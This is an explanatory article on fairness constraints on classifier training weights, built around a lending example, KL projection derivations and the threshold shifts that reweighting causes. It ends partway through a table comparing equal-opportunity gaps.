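# Fairness constraints on training weights: what they do and do not guarantee about a classifier's predictions

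## What is a fairness constraint on training weights?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Machine learning builds the rule from past cases whose outcomes are known. Each past case can have a weight, a number that sets how much it counts during training. A fairness constraint on training weights restricts these weights, usually so that two groups of people count about equally. Training on balanced examples is intended to make the classifier treat the groups more evenly, but it may not, because the constraint applies to the examples rather than to the classifier's decisions.

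An imaginary lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Group 0 has 800 of them, of whom 600 repaid. Group 1 has the other 200, of whom 100 repaid. The lender wants a classifier that predicts repayment, and will approve applicants who are predicted to repay.

### Weighted training

Training is a search. Among all the rules that a learning method can express, it looks for one with a small total loss, where the loss is a penalty for bad predictions. With weights, the total is

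L(h) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the classifier, xᵢ contains the features of borrower i (such as income and credit history), yᵢ is the recorded outcome, called the label, and ℓ is the loss on that prediction. The weights wᵢ are never negative and sum to 1. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, and every borrower has weight 1/1,000, so L(h) is the share of borrowers that the classifier gets wrong.

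The records fall into four cells by group and label. The table gives the size of each cell and the number of approvals an ordinary classifier might produce if the lender ran it on these records.

| Cell | Borrowers | Total weight if all count equally | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid | 600 | 0.60 | 540 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 200 | 0.20 | 60 |
| Group 1, repaid | 100 | 0.10 | 70 |
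| Group 1, defaulted | 100 | 0.10 | 20 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, meaning here that they repaid. It is 600/800 = 0.75 in group 0 and 100/200 = 0.50 in group 1. The classifier makes 120 mistakes on group 0 and 50 on group 1, so its loss under equal weights is 170/1000 = 0.17.

Now suppose the lender gives each group half of the total weight. Each borrower in group 0 then has weight 0.5/800 = 0.000625 and each borrower in group 1 has weight 0.5/200 = 0.0025, so a mistake on group 1 adds four times as much to the loss. The same classifier's loss rises to 120 × 0.000625 + 50 × 0.0025 = 0.20, although its predictions haven't changed. The new weights can also change which of two rules has the lower loss. A rule that makes 30 more mistakes on group 0 and 10 fewer on group 1 has a higher loss than the old classifier when every borrower has the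 same weight, but a lower loss under the new weights. If the learning method can express such a rule, retraining may find it.

A weight of 4 thus works much like four copies of the same borrower. The *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, describes weights this way. It adds that many learners respond only to the relative size of the weights, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Several learners do depend on the scale, however, and in version 1.8 some of the library's learners did not yet reproduce the effect of copying exactly.

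### Fairness as a property of predictions

The usual fairness measures compare error rates or approval rates between groups. Write A for the group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 meaning "repays". The true positive rate (TPR) of group a is the share of its actual repayers that the classifier approves:

TPRₐ = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

In the example, the true positive rate (TPR) is 540/600 = 0.90 for group 0 and 70/100 = 0.70 for group 1. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers who get no loan, FNRₐ = 1 − TPRₐ, or 0.10 and 0.30. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters that the classifier approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), or 60/200 = 0.30 and 20/100 = 0.20.

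Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria built from these rates, and explained them through loans. Equal opportunity holds when people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The distance from it is the equal opportunity gap:

|TPR₁ − TPR₀| = |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20

Since FNR is 1 − TPR, the gap in false negative rates is the same size as the gap in true positive rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) use the false negative rate in *Reweighting is not Harmless* because their concern is medicine, where a false negative is a patient whose illness goes unnoticed. Equalized odds is stricter because it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The lender's classifier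 meets neither requirement, with a gap of 0.20 in true positive rates and 0.10 in false positive rates.

Demographic parity ignores the true label and compares approval rates alone. Its gap is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)| = |90/200 − 600/800| = 0.30

These criteria can conflict when base rates differ between groups. A perfect classifier would approve exactly the people who repay, so its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be the difference in base rates, 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out this classifier, and for allowing a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval rates match. Imperfect classifiers can face the same conflict. If equalized odds holds, each group's approval rate is TPR × (base rate) + FPR × (1 − base rate), with the same TPR and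 FPR for every group, so the demographic parity gap equals |TPR − FPR| times the difference in base rates. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the gap is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

The choice of criterion also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues (2016) calculated this from a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from a borrower whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%. Using one score threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity kept 92.8%, those for equalized odds 80.2%, and those for demographic parity 69.8%. The textbook chapter *Classification*, which revisits the data, warns that such figures may be too pessimistic because only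 the thresholds could be adjusted, and the score could not be retrained to meet a criterion. In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) followed earlier work in recommending equalized odds for credit scoring. They argue that demographic parity disregards real differences in repayment, and that a default hurts the borrower more than the lender.

*Classification* points out that work on loan default often calls default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues code repayment as 1 but use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, the half of equalized odds that Hardt and colleagues' definition of equal opportunity leaves out. From here on, repayment is the positive label in the lending example, and equal opportunity means equal true positive rates.

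Hardt and colleagues call all these criteria "oblivious", because the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group is enough to decide whether they hold. For two groups and two labels, that distribution is eight numbers, the approvals and refusals for each of the four combinations of group and outcome. Checking the criteria doesn't require knowing how the classifier was built or what weights were used in training.

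### Three places to intervene

A lender who finds a gap of 0.20 can try to reduce it by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished predictions. Researchers still commonly call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. For example, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested techniques from all three categories on models that predict who stays in treatment for opioid addiction.

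One way to change the data is to flip the labels of selected people, so that some defaulters in group 1 would enter training as repayers. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a method that does this. Other methods rewrite the features until they carry no information about the group. This guarantees demographic parity because, as *Classification* explains, a classifier that sees only features independent of the group must make predictions independent of the group too. Weights set by group and label do not guarantee demographic parity, since they leave the features unchanged and the features may still reveal the group.

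Changing the objective adds fairness to the quantity that training minimises, for instance through a penalty when the predictions carry information about group membership. This can give the most useful classifier for a given level of fairness, because training optimises for both. However, the lender needs the raw data and control of training, and the technique often works only with certain kinds of model.

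Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model. The lender could lower the score that group 1 needs for approval until the classifier approves 90 of the group's 100 repayers, and equal opportunity would then hold on these records. The classifier would also approve more of the group's defaulters, unless the score separated repayers from defaulters perfectly. The lender can use this method even on a purchased model whose internals it cannot access.

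*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) classifies weighting as pre-processing, describing it as a change in how much each data point contributes to the loss. But the boundaries between categories are loose, and *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a course text, notes that resampling the data fits into two of them. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) adjust the weights again before each round of training and describe their method as in-processing.

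### Why people choose weights

Much of the appeal of these weights is convenience. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, stress that once the weights are set, any off-the-shelf learner can be trained with them. The learner only has to accept weights, a condition that *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, states for the weights of Kamiran and Calders. For learners that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed duplicating some people's records and dropping others until the four cells have the desired sizes.

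Weights also leave the records unchanged, so a default stays a default and an applicant's income stays as reported. Jiang and Nachum see a legal advantage in this, since a court might regard training on altered labels or features as training on falsified data. They cite legal scholarship but no ruling, so the concern is better read as a reason for caution than as settled law.

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding on a loan, and to treat two people with the same score differently because of it. *Classification* reports this as a common objection to post-processing. It is clearly relevant to lending in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. With weights, the lender needs group membership only for past borrowers, and the finished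 classifier can work without it.

The classifier can still infer group membership without receiving it as an input, because many features that are each only slightly correlated with it can together predict it well. This is why deleting the group from the data is a poor remedy, and the same information remains when the lender trains with weights.

### A constraint with no classifier in it

Asiaee and Aryan give the general form of a fairness constraint on weights:

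|Σ wᵢ g(i)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training examples. Each g(i) is a fixed number, which in the paper's examples depends only on the recorded group and label of example i. The slack ε is the amount of imbalance the constraint allows. A lender can impose several such constraints at once, though the common fairness notions require only one or two.

The simplest choice is g(i) = 1 for borrowers in group 1 and −1 for borrowers in group 0. The sum is then the total weight on group 1 minus the total weight on group 0. If all 1,000 borrowers have equal weight, the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the constraint for any ε below 0.6. The sum is 0 if each group has half the weight. The equal-opportunity version works the same way but counts only the borrowers who repaid.

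The equal opportunity gap is also a sum over examples, and it helps to set the two side by side. On the lender's records, with ŷᵢ for the prediction on borrower i, it is

|(1/100) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/600) Σ ŷᵢ|

where the sum on the left covers the repayers of group 1 and the sum on the right covers those of group 0. Every term contains a prediction. The weight constraint has none, so the lender can check it before any classifier exists, and its value stays the same whatever classifier comes out. Give each group half of the weight, and consider two extreme rules. One approves everybody and has an equal opportunity gap of 0. The other approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1, for a gap of 1, the largest possible. The weights satisfy the constraint perfectly in both cases. Training on them may well favour some rules over others, but the inequality itself excludes neither.

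Kamiran and Calders defined discrimination in a labelled dataset as the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels, and discrimination in a classifier as the difference between their shares of positive predictions. In their example of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women were accepted, so the difference in the data is 40 percentage points before any classifier is trained. For the lender, the dataset measure is 0.25 and the classifier measure is 0.30, so the classifier widens the difference that was in its data. Kamiran and Calders designed their weights to bring the dataset measure to zero. To find out what happened to the classifier measure, they had to train classifiers and test them on separate, unmodified data.

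Asiaee and Aryan call this kind of constraint a "reweighting surrogate" for fairness, a stand-in for the property people actually want. They write that it bounds "a weighted average over training examples, *not* a property of the classifier's predictions". They offer no theorem linking the weighted average to the predictions, and leave that link to experiment.

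## What does the equal-opportunity weight constraint require?

The equal-opportunity constraint counts only the weight on positives, the people whose true label is 1. Asiaee and Aryan obtain it from their general form by setting

g(i) = 1[yᵢ = 1] · (1[aᵢ = 1] − 1[aᵢ = 0])

where aᵢ is the group of example i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So g(i) is 1 for a positive in group 1, −1 for a positive in group 0, and 0 for every negative. Write w(A=1, Y=1) for the total weight on the positives of group 1. The constraint |Σ wᵢ g(i)| ≤ ε then becomes

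|w(A=1, Y=1) − w(A=0, Y=1)| ≤ ε

Asiaee and Aryan require the slack ε to be greater than zero. Setting ε = 0 makes the arithmetic easier, but the two totals must then be exactly equal.

For example, a dataset of 1,000 people might have 600 in group 1, of whom 240 are positive, and 400 in group 0, of whom 80 are positive. The base rates are then 0.40 and 0.20. If everyone has weight 1/1,000, the positives in group 1 have a total weight of 0.24 and those in group 0 have a total weight of 0.08. The difference is 0.16, so these weights break the constraint for any ε below 0.16.

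### Versions for other fairness criteria

The demographic parity version compares the groups' total weights, as in the lending example, using g(i) = 1[aᵢ = 1] − 1[aᵢ = 0]. Here the totals are 0.60 and 0.40. This version can hold while the equal-opportunity version fails. When the lender gave each group half of the weight, the repayers in group 0 had a total weight of 600 × 0.000625 = 0.375, and those in group 1 had a total weight of 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25.

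Equalized odds needs two constraints, the one on positives and its counterpart for negatives:

|w(A=1, Y=0) − w(A=0, Y=0)| ≤ ε

With equal weights, the 360 negatives in group 1 have a total weight of 0.36, and the 320 negatives in group 0 have a total weight of 0.32. At ε = 0.05, equal weights satisfy the constraint on negatives and violate only the constraint on positives.

These constraints are named after criteria for predictions, but they relate to each other differently than those criteria do. If the equalized odds constraint holds exactly, the groups' positives have the same total weight and so do their negatives. The group totals are then equal, so the demographic parity constraint also holds. One set of weights can therefore satisfy all three constraints even on data with unequal base rates, where no useful classifier could satisfy all three criteria.

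### Finding the closest weights that comply

Many sets of weights satisfy the constraint. Asiaee and Aryan start from some weights q and choose the complying weights w that are closest to q, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(w‖q) = Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when w and q are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing q with the closest w that satisfies the constraint is called the KL projection. In the boosting method, q changes from round to round, but the mathematics is the same for any q, including equal weights.

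The absolute value in the constraint stands for two limits, Σ wᵢ g(i) ≤ ε and −Σ wᵢ g(i) ≤ ε. The Lagrangian adds each limit to the quantity being minimised, with multipliers λ⁺ and λ⁻ that cannot be negative. A third multiplier, ν, handles the requirement that the weights sum to 1:

Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ) + λ⁺(Σ wᵢ g(i) − ε) + λ⁻(−Σ wᵢ g(i) − ε) + ν(Σ wᵢ − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each wᵢ is zero:

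log(wᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 + (λ⁺ − λ⁻) g(i) + ν = 0

Write λ for λ⁺ − λ⁻ and solve for wᵢ. The terms 1 and ν are the same for every example, so they affect only the overall scale, which the requirement of a sum of 1 fixes:

wᵢ = qᵢ exp(−λ g(i)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ qᵢ exp(−λ g(i))

A positive λ multiplies the weights of group 1's positives by e^(−λ), which shrinks them, and the weights of group 0's positives by e^λ, which enlarges them. All weights are then divided by Z so that they sum to 1. For negatives, g(i) is 0 and the exponential is 1, so their weights change only from qᵢ to qᵢ/Z. The ratio between the weights of any two negatives therefore stays the same, as does the ratio for any two positives in the same group.

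The value of λ is still unknown. The solution above implies log(wᵢ/qᵢ) = −λ g(i) − log Z(λ). Substituting this into the Lagrangian cancels the terms in λ g(i) and leaves

−log Z(λ) − ε(λ⁺ + λ⁻)

The dual problem is to make this expression as large as possible. Raising λ⁺ and λ⁻ by the same amount leaves λ unchanged and lowers the value, so at the best point one of them is zero and their sum is |λ|. Finding λ thus means minimising

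log Z(λ) + ε|λ|

This function is convex, so a standard optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It also has only one unknown per constraint, however many people are in the data. At the best λ, the distance between the old and new weights is KL(w‖q) = −log Z(λ) − ε|λ|. (The paper's appendix drops a sign in the last step of its derivation, but this formula is right.)

In the example, the projection leaves the weights at q if ε is 0.16 or more. This follows from the dual, where the slope of log Z(λ) at λ = 0 is minus the starting difference between the two positive totals, or −0.16. Moving λ away from zero therefore lowers log Z by at most 0.16 per unit, while the term ε|λ| adds ε per unit. When ε is at least 0.16, the move cannot lower the dual objective, so λ stays at 0.

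Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020) had already used this kind of projection in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*. They also minimised a KL divergence and obtained an exponential solution with a small dual problem, but they fixed certain averages exactly, so their dual has no term in ε. They also spread the probability over every possible combination of features, including combinations that nobody in the dataset has, which weights on existing examples cannot do. They criticise reweighting for being limited to the given data, and warn that classifiers trained on reweighted data may generalise poorly.

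### The projection on 1,000 people

At ε = 0 the two positive totals must come out equal:

0.24 e^(−λ) = 0.08 e^λ

So e^(2λ) = 3 and e^λ = √3, about 1.732. Before normalisation, each positive cell weighs 0.1386, and the negatives still weigh 0.36 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 0, so Z = 0.1386 + 0.1386 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.957. Dividing by Z gives about 0.145 for each positive cell, 0.376 for the negatives of group 1 and 0.334 for those of group 0. The KL divergence is −log 0.957, or about 0.044.

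Each positive in group 0 now has weight 0.00181, and each positive in group 1 has weight 0.00060. This three-to-one ratio offsets the difference in the number of positives, which is 80 in group 0 and 240 in group 1. The weight of each negative has risen slightly, from 0.00100 to 0.00104.

As a side effect, the projection lowers the combined weight of both groups' positives from 0.32 to 0.29, so training treats positive labels as rarer than they are. Before normalisation, the projection moves both positive cells to their geometric mean, √(0.24 × 0.08) = 0.139, which is below their ordinary average of 0.16. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is always below their average, so the exact projection lowers the weight on positives whenever it changes anything.

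With a slack of 0.05, the projection stops earlier, at e^λ = 1.458. The positive cells then have weights of 0.171 and 0.121, exactly 0.05 apart, and the divergence is about 0.021, less than half the divergence under exact equality.

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) satisfies the same constraint without the side effect. It multiplies the weight of each positive by the total number of positives divided by twice the number of positives in that person's group. Here the factors are 320/480 = 0.67 for group 1 and 320/160 = 2 for group 0. Each group's positives then have a total weight of 0.16, and the total weights of the two groups' negatives stay at 0.36 and 0.32.

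The KL divergence of these weights from the original ones is 0.046, barely above the projection's 0.044. By total variation distance, which is the share of total weight that moves from some examples to others, the weights of Han and colleagues are closer to the original ones, at 0.08 compared with 0.095 for the projection. The projection's weights are therefore the closest only by KL divergence, which Asiaee and Aryan chose because it fits the way boosting updates weights.

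### Other meanings of "balanced"

The weights of Kamiran and Calders aim at a different target. They make group and label statistically independent in the weighted data, while keeping the overall share of positives. The weight for a person in group a with label y is

W(a, y) = P(A=a) P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y)

The numerator is the share of people who would be in the cell if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share who are in it. A cell that is smaller than it would be under independence gets a weight above 1, and a larger one gets a weight below 1. For the positives of group 1, the share under independence is 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 and the actual share is 0.24, so the weight is 0.192/0.24 = 0.8. The positives of group 0 get a weight of 0.128/0.08 = 1.6. The negatives get 1.13 in group 1 and 0.85 in group 0.

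After this reweighing, 32% of each group's weight is on positives. But group 1 still has 0.60 of the total weight, so its positives weigh 0.192 and group 0's weigh 0.128. The difference of 0.064 violates the equal-opportunity constraint at ε = 0.05.

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) proposed weights that balance the labels one to one within each group, for theoretical reasons related to equalized odds. Each person's weight is proportional to the size of their group divided by the size of their cell. Group 1 again keeps 0.60 of the total weight and group 0 keeps 0.40, but half of each group's weight goes to its positives, so the positive cells weigh 0.30 and 0.20. These are further from equal than under the Kamiran–Calders weights. The paper also tested a variant that gives all four cells the same total weight.

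| Rule | Positives, group 1 | Positives, group 0 | Negatives, group 1 | Negatives, group 0 | Difference between positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.160 |
| KL projection, ε = 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.376 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Positives split equally, negatives unchanged | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.192 | 0.128 | 0.408 | 0.272 | 0.064 |
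| Labels balanced within each group | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Half of the weight to each group | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| All four cells equal | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

A little algebra explains the disagreement. The ratio between the two positive totals is a product:

w(A=1, Y=1) / w(A=0, Y=1) = (ratio of group totals) × (ratio of weighted base rates)

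A group's weighted base rate is the share of its weight that is on its positives. Before reweighting, the ratio of the groups' total weights is 1.5, which comes from group size, and the ratio of their base rates is 2, so the product is 3. Kamiran–Calders reweighing and label balancing within groups both set the ratio of base rates to 1 and leave the ratio of total weights at 1.5. Giving each group half of the weight sets the ratio of total weights to 1 and leaves the ratio of base rates at 2. The equal-opportunity constraint at ε = 0 requires the product to be 1 but doesn't fix either ratio. Celis and colleagues treat the two ratios as separate measures of a dataset, called the representation rate and the statistical rate, and their method can control each of them.

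If the groups are the same size, the first factor is already 1 and much of the conflict disappears. In Kamiran and Calders' example, five of the ten job applicants are women and five are men. The four accepted men get a weight of 0.75 each and the two accepted women get 1.5 each, so the accepted applicants of each sex have a total weight of 3 out of 10. These weights satisfy the equal-opportunity constraint exactly, although Kamiran and Calders did not design them for it.

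"Joint balance" has two meanings in these papers. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define a "jointly balanced" distribution by the same formula as the Kamiran–Calders weights. Han and colleagues use "joint balance" for data in which all four cells are equal. Schrouff and colleagues mention equal cells as one way of carrying out their kind of balancing, but the two definitions agree only if groups and labels are each split evenly. In the example, the Kamiran–Calders formula puts 0.128 on the positives of group 0, while making the cells equal puts 0.25 there.

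"Demographic parity" is just as ambiguous when applied to weights. Asiaee and Aryan use it to mean equal group totals, which leaves the weighted base rates at 0.40 and 0.20. A perfect classifier would then still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 on the weighted data. Ionescu and colleagues associate the term with the Kamiran–Calders weights, under which a perfect classifier would have no gap on the weighted data. Schrouff and colleagues similarly point out that balancing only the groups or only the labels does not make groups and labels independent. Anyone who reports training on balanced data therefore needs to say which totals or rates were equal.

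### Equal totals are not equal rates

Asiaee and Aryan call their constraint "mass-balanced" because it compares the total weight, or mass, on each group's positives. It can therefore fail even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose group 1 has 800 people with 400 positives, and group 0 has 200 people with 100 positives. Half of each group is positive, so the Kamiran–Calders weights would all be 1. But with these weights, group 1's positives have 0.40 of the total weight and group 0's have 0.10, so the equal-opportunity constraint fails.

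Projecting at ε = 0 gives each positive cell a total weight of 0.222 and leaves the negative cells at 0.444 in group 1 and 0.111 in group 0. In the weighted data, one third of group 1 is positive, compared with two thirds of group 0. The projection created this difference in base rates, which the original data did not have.

The constraint can also hold when base rates are unequal. Suppose group 1 has 100 positives among 800 people and group 0 has 100 among 200. The base rates are 0.125 and 0.50, about as unequal as in many disputed datasets. If all 1,000 people are weighted equally, the positives in each group have a total weight of 0.10, so the constraint holds exactly and the projection changes nothing.

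True positive rates are also averages within a cell, so the cell's size cancels out. In the 1,000-person example, each positive in group 1 contributes 1/240 to that group's true positive rate, and each positive in group 0 contributes 1/80 to its own. A constraint on the average weight per positive would mirror this, but ordinary equal weights already satisfy it, so it would not change the training. The constraint on totals changes the training by making the smaller cell count as much as the larger one. How this affects a classifier depends on the learner and the features.

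### When the constraint does nothing, and when it removes the positives

If ε is large, the constraint can have no effect on real data. Adult, a standard benchmark of United States census data, is used to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives its ratio of positives to negatives as 1 to 3.03. Kamiran and Calders counted 32,650 men and 16,192 women in it, and found that the share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among the men. By these figures, high-earning men have about 0.21 of the total weight and high-earning women about 0.04, a difference of about 0.17.

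With ε = 0.25, the projection would therefore leave equal weights on Adult unchanged. The same slack took effect in Asiaee and Aryan's boosting runs because boosting itself makes the weights unequal as it updates them between rounds, but a slack of 0.40 never did. Balancing the labels within each sex would not help with this constraint either. Men's positive examples would carry about 0.33 of the total weight and women's about 0.17, so the difference would again be about 0.17.

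At the other extreme, the constraint holds if every positive has zero weight, because both totals are then 0 and so is their difference. Only negatives would affect training, and a rule that rejects everybody would have zero loss. The inequality allows this because it limits the difference between the totals but sets no minimum for either.

The KL projection guards against that outcome because it multiplies weights by exponentials, which are never zero. The protection weakens when one group has very few positives. If group 0 in the 1,000-person example had only one positive among its 400 people, the exact projection would cut the total weight on positives from 0.241 to about 0.039, almost entirely by shrinking the weights of group 1's 240 positives. If group 0 had no positives, exact equality would force the weight of every positive in group 1 to zero.

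In the single-positive case, Han and colleagues' alternative would keep the positives' share of the total training weight at 24.1%, but half of that, about 12% of the total, would go to one person. The projection gives the same person about 2%. Giving all four cells equal weight would raise that person's share to 25%, and Han and colleagues warn that this rule is highly vulnerable to the size of minority groups.

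## How do changed weights change predictions, and can they widen the gap?

The effect of weights is easiest to understand for an ideal group-aware classifier. This classifier uses each person's group as well as their features, can treat the groups differently without limit, and has learned the true probabilities from unlimited data. Real classifiers lack some of these properties, so the effect of weights on them is harder to predict.

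Here, η is the probability that a person with certain features in a certain group is positive. With equal weights, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes predicts positive whenever η is above 0.5, because positive is then the more likely label. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, start from this textbook result and ask how fairness requirements change it. Weights change it by moving the 0.5 threshold.

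### From weights to thresholds

Suppose that 100 people in group 1 of the 1,000-person example have the same features, and that 60 of them are positive. With equal weights, the ideal classifier accepts all 100 (predicts that they are positive) and makes 40 mistakes. The KL projection at ε = 0 multiplies the weight of each positive in group 1 by 1/√3, or 0.577, relative to a negative. The 60 positives then weigh as much as 34.6 negatives, less than the 40 negatives among them. Rejecting all 100 now gives the lower loss, so the classifier rejects them.

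In general, let u⁺ and u⁻ be the numbers by which a weighting rule multiplies the weights of a group's positives and negatives. The odds that the classifier learns from the weighted data are

η/(1 − η) × u⁺/u⁻

It accepts a person when these odds are above 1, which happens when η is above

τ = u⁻/(u⁺ + u⁻)

The normalising constant Z multiplies both u⁺ and u⁻, so it cancels in the ratio u⁺/u⁻. For group 1, this ratio is 0.577 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.634. For group 0, the ratio is 1.732 and the threshold falls to 0.366.

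The derivation requires weights that depend only on group and label, which change how much a cell counts but not the mix of features inside it. Zeng and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse, choosing the thresholds and then working out the cell sizes that would produce them. The idea is older than fairness research. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to change the share of negatives in a training set so that an ordinary learner makes the best decisions when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes weighting the examples and shifting the threshold as alternative ways to handle such costs.

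Most learners minimise a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, but the threshold comes out the same. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, restate a condition, due to Scott, under which a convex loss leads to the right decisions for a threshold α. If L₁ is the loss on a positive and L₋₁ the loss on a negative, both as functions of the classifier's score, then L₁ must fall and L₋₁ must rise at a score of zero, and their slopes must satisfy

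α L₁′(0) + (1 − α) L₋₁′(0) = 0

The logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½ at zero, which gives α = 0.5. Weights change the slopes to −u⁺/2 and u⁻/2, which gives α = u⁻/(u⁺ + u⁻), the threshold derived above.

The table applies the formula to the weighting rules already introduced for the 1,000 people.

| Rule | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 0.500 | 0.500 |
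| KL projection, ε = 0.05 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| KL projection, ε = 0 | 0.634 | 0.366 |
| Positives split equally, negatives unchanged | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.586 | 0.347 |
| Labels balanced within each group | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| All four cells equal | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Half of the weight to each group | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Balancing the labels within each group moves each group's threshold to that group's base rate, which makes acceptance easier in both groups. The other rules that move the thresholds make acceptance harder in group 1 and easier in group 0.

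The size of the shift is clearer in log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)). The exact projection lowers the log-odds of everyone in group 1 by 0.549 and raises those of everyone in group 0 by the same amount. This number is the projection's multiplier λ. It equals half the logarithm of 240/80, the ratio between the groups' numbers of positives, and depends on nothing else about the groups. For Kamiran–Calders reweighing, Ionescu and colleagues give the shift as the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's own base rate. In the example, that is −0.35 for group 1 and +0.63 for group 0. The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's. Ionescu and colleagues use this to explain the harm to small groups in their simulations.

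### Total group weight has no effect on the ideal classifier

Giving each group half of the weight leaves both thresholds at 0.5. The rule multiplies everyone's weight within a group by the same number, so u⁺ equals u⁻ and their ratio is 1. An ideal group-aware classifier in effect solves a separate problem for each group, and giving one problem more weight doesn't change either solution.

The demographic parity constraint of Asiaee and Aryan balances only these group totals. For the ideal classifier, the projection onto it therefore changes no decisions when it starts from equal weights, however unequal the groups' acceptance rates are. Actual demographic parity usually requires different thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write the most accurate rule for a permitted gap in acceptance rates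 as one that accepts a person in group a when their log-odds exceed

log[(pₐ + t)/(pₐ − t)] for group 1, and log[(pₐ − t)/(pₐ + t)] for group 0

where pₐ is the group's share of the population and t is a number chosen to bring the gap within the permitted limit. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and t = 0.1, the thresholds on η are 0.583 and 0.375. To produce them with weights, a developer would have to change the balance between positives and negatives inside each group.

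The equal-opportunity constraint can also hold without affecting any decision. Suppose each person in group 0 gets three times the weight of each person in group 1. The positives in each group then have 13.3% of the total weight, so the constraint holds exactly, and both groups' thresholds stay at 0.5. The KL projection gives different weights because it minimizes divergence from equal weights, and its solution has a divergence of 0.044, compared with 0.145 for this one. The thresholds therefore shift because of how the projection satisfies the constraint, which doesn't itself require a shift.

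### The same weights can close a gap or widen it

The following two hypothetical populations have the same cell counts as the 1,000-person example, so every rule in the table gives them the same weights and thresholds. Group 1 is identical in both. Group 0 has 400 people and 80 positives in both, but its probabilities are distributed differently.

| Probability η | Group 1, both populations | Group 0, first population | Group 0, second population |
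|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Lower | 250 (20 positives) | 330 (40 positives) | 290 (4 positives) |

In the first population, the features are weak predictors for group 0, and half of the group's positives are people who look very unlikely to be positive. In the second population, the features predict group 0's positives well, and 60 of the 80 positives have η = 0.8.

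With equal weights, the ideal classifier accepts everyone at 0.8 and 0.6. In group 1, these people include 120 + 60 = 180 of the 240 positives, for a true positive rate of 0.75. After the exact projection, group 1's threshold of 0.634 excludes the people at 0.6, and its true positive rate falls to 120/240 = 0.50. Group 0's threshold of 0.366 lets in the people at 0.4.

| Population and weights | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 0 | Equal opportunity gap |
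|---|---|---|---|
| First, equal weights | 0.750 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
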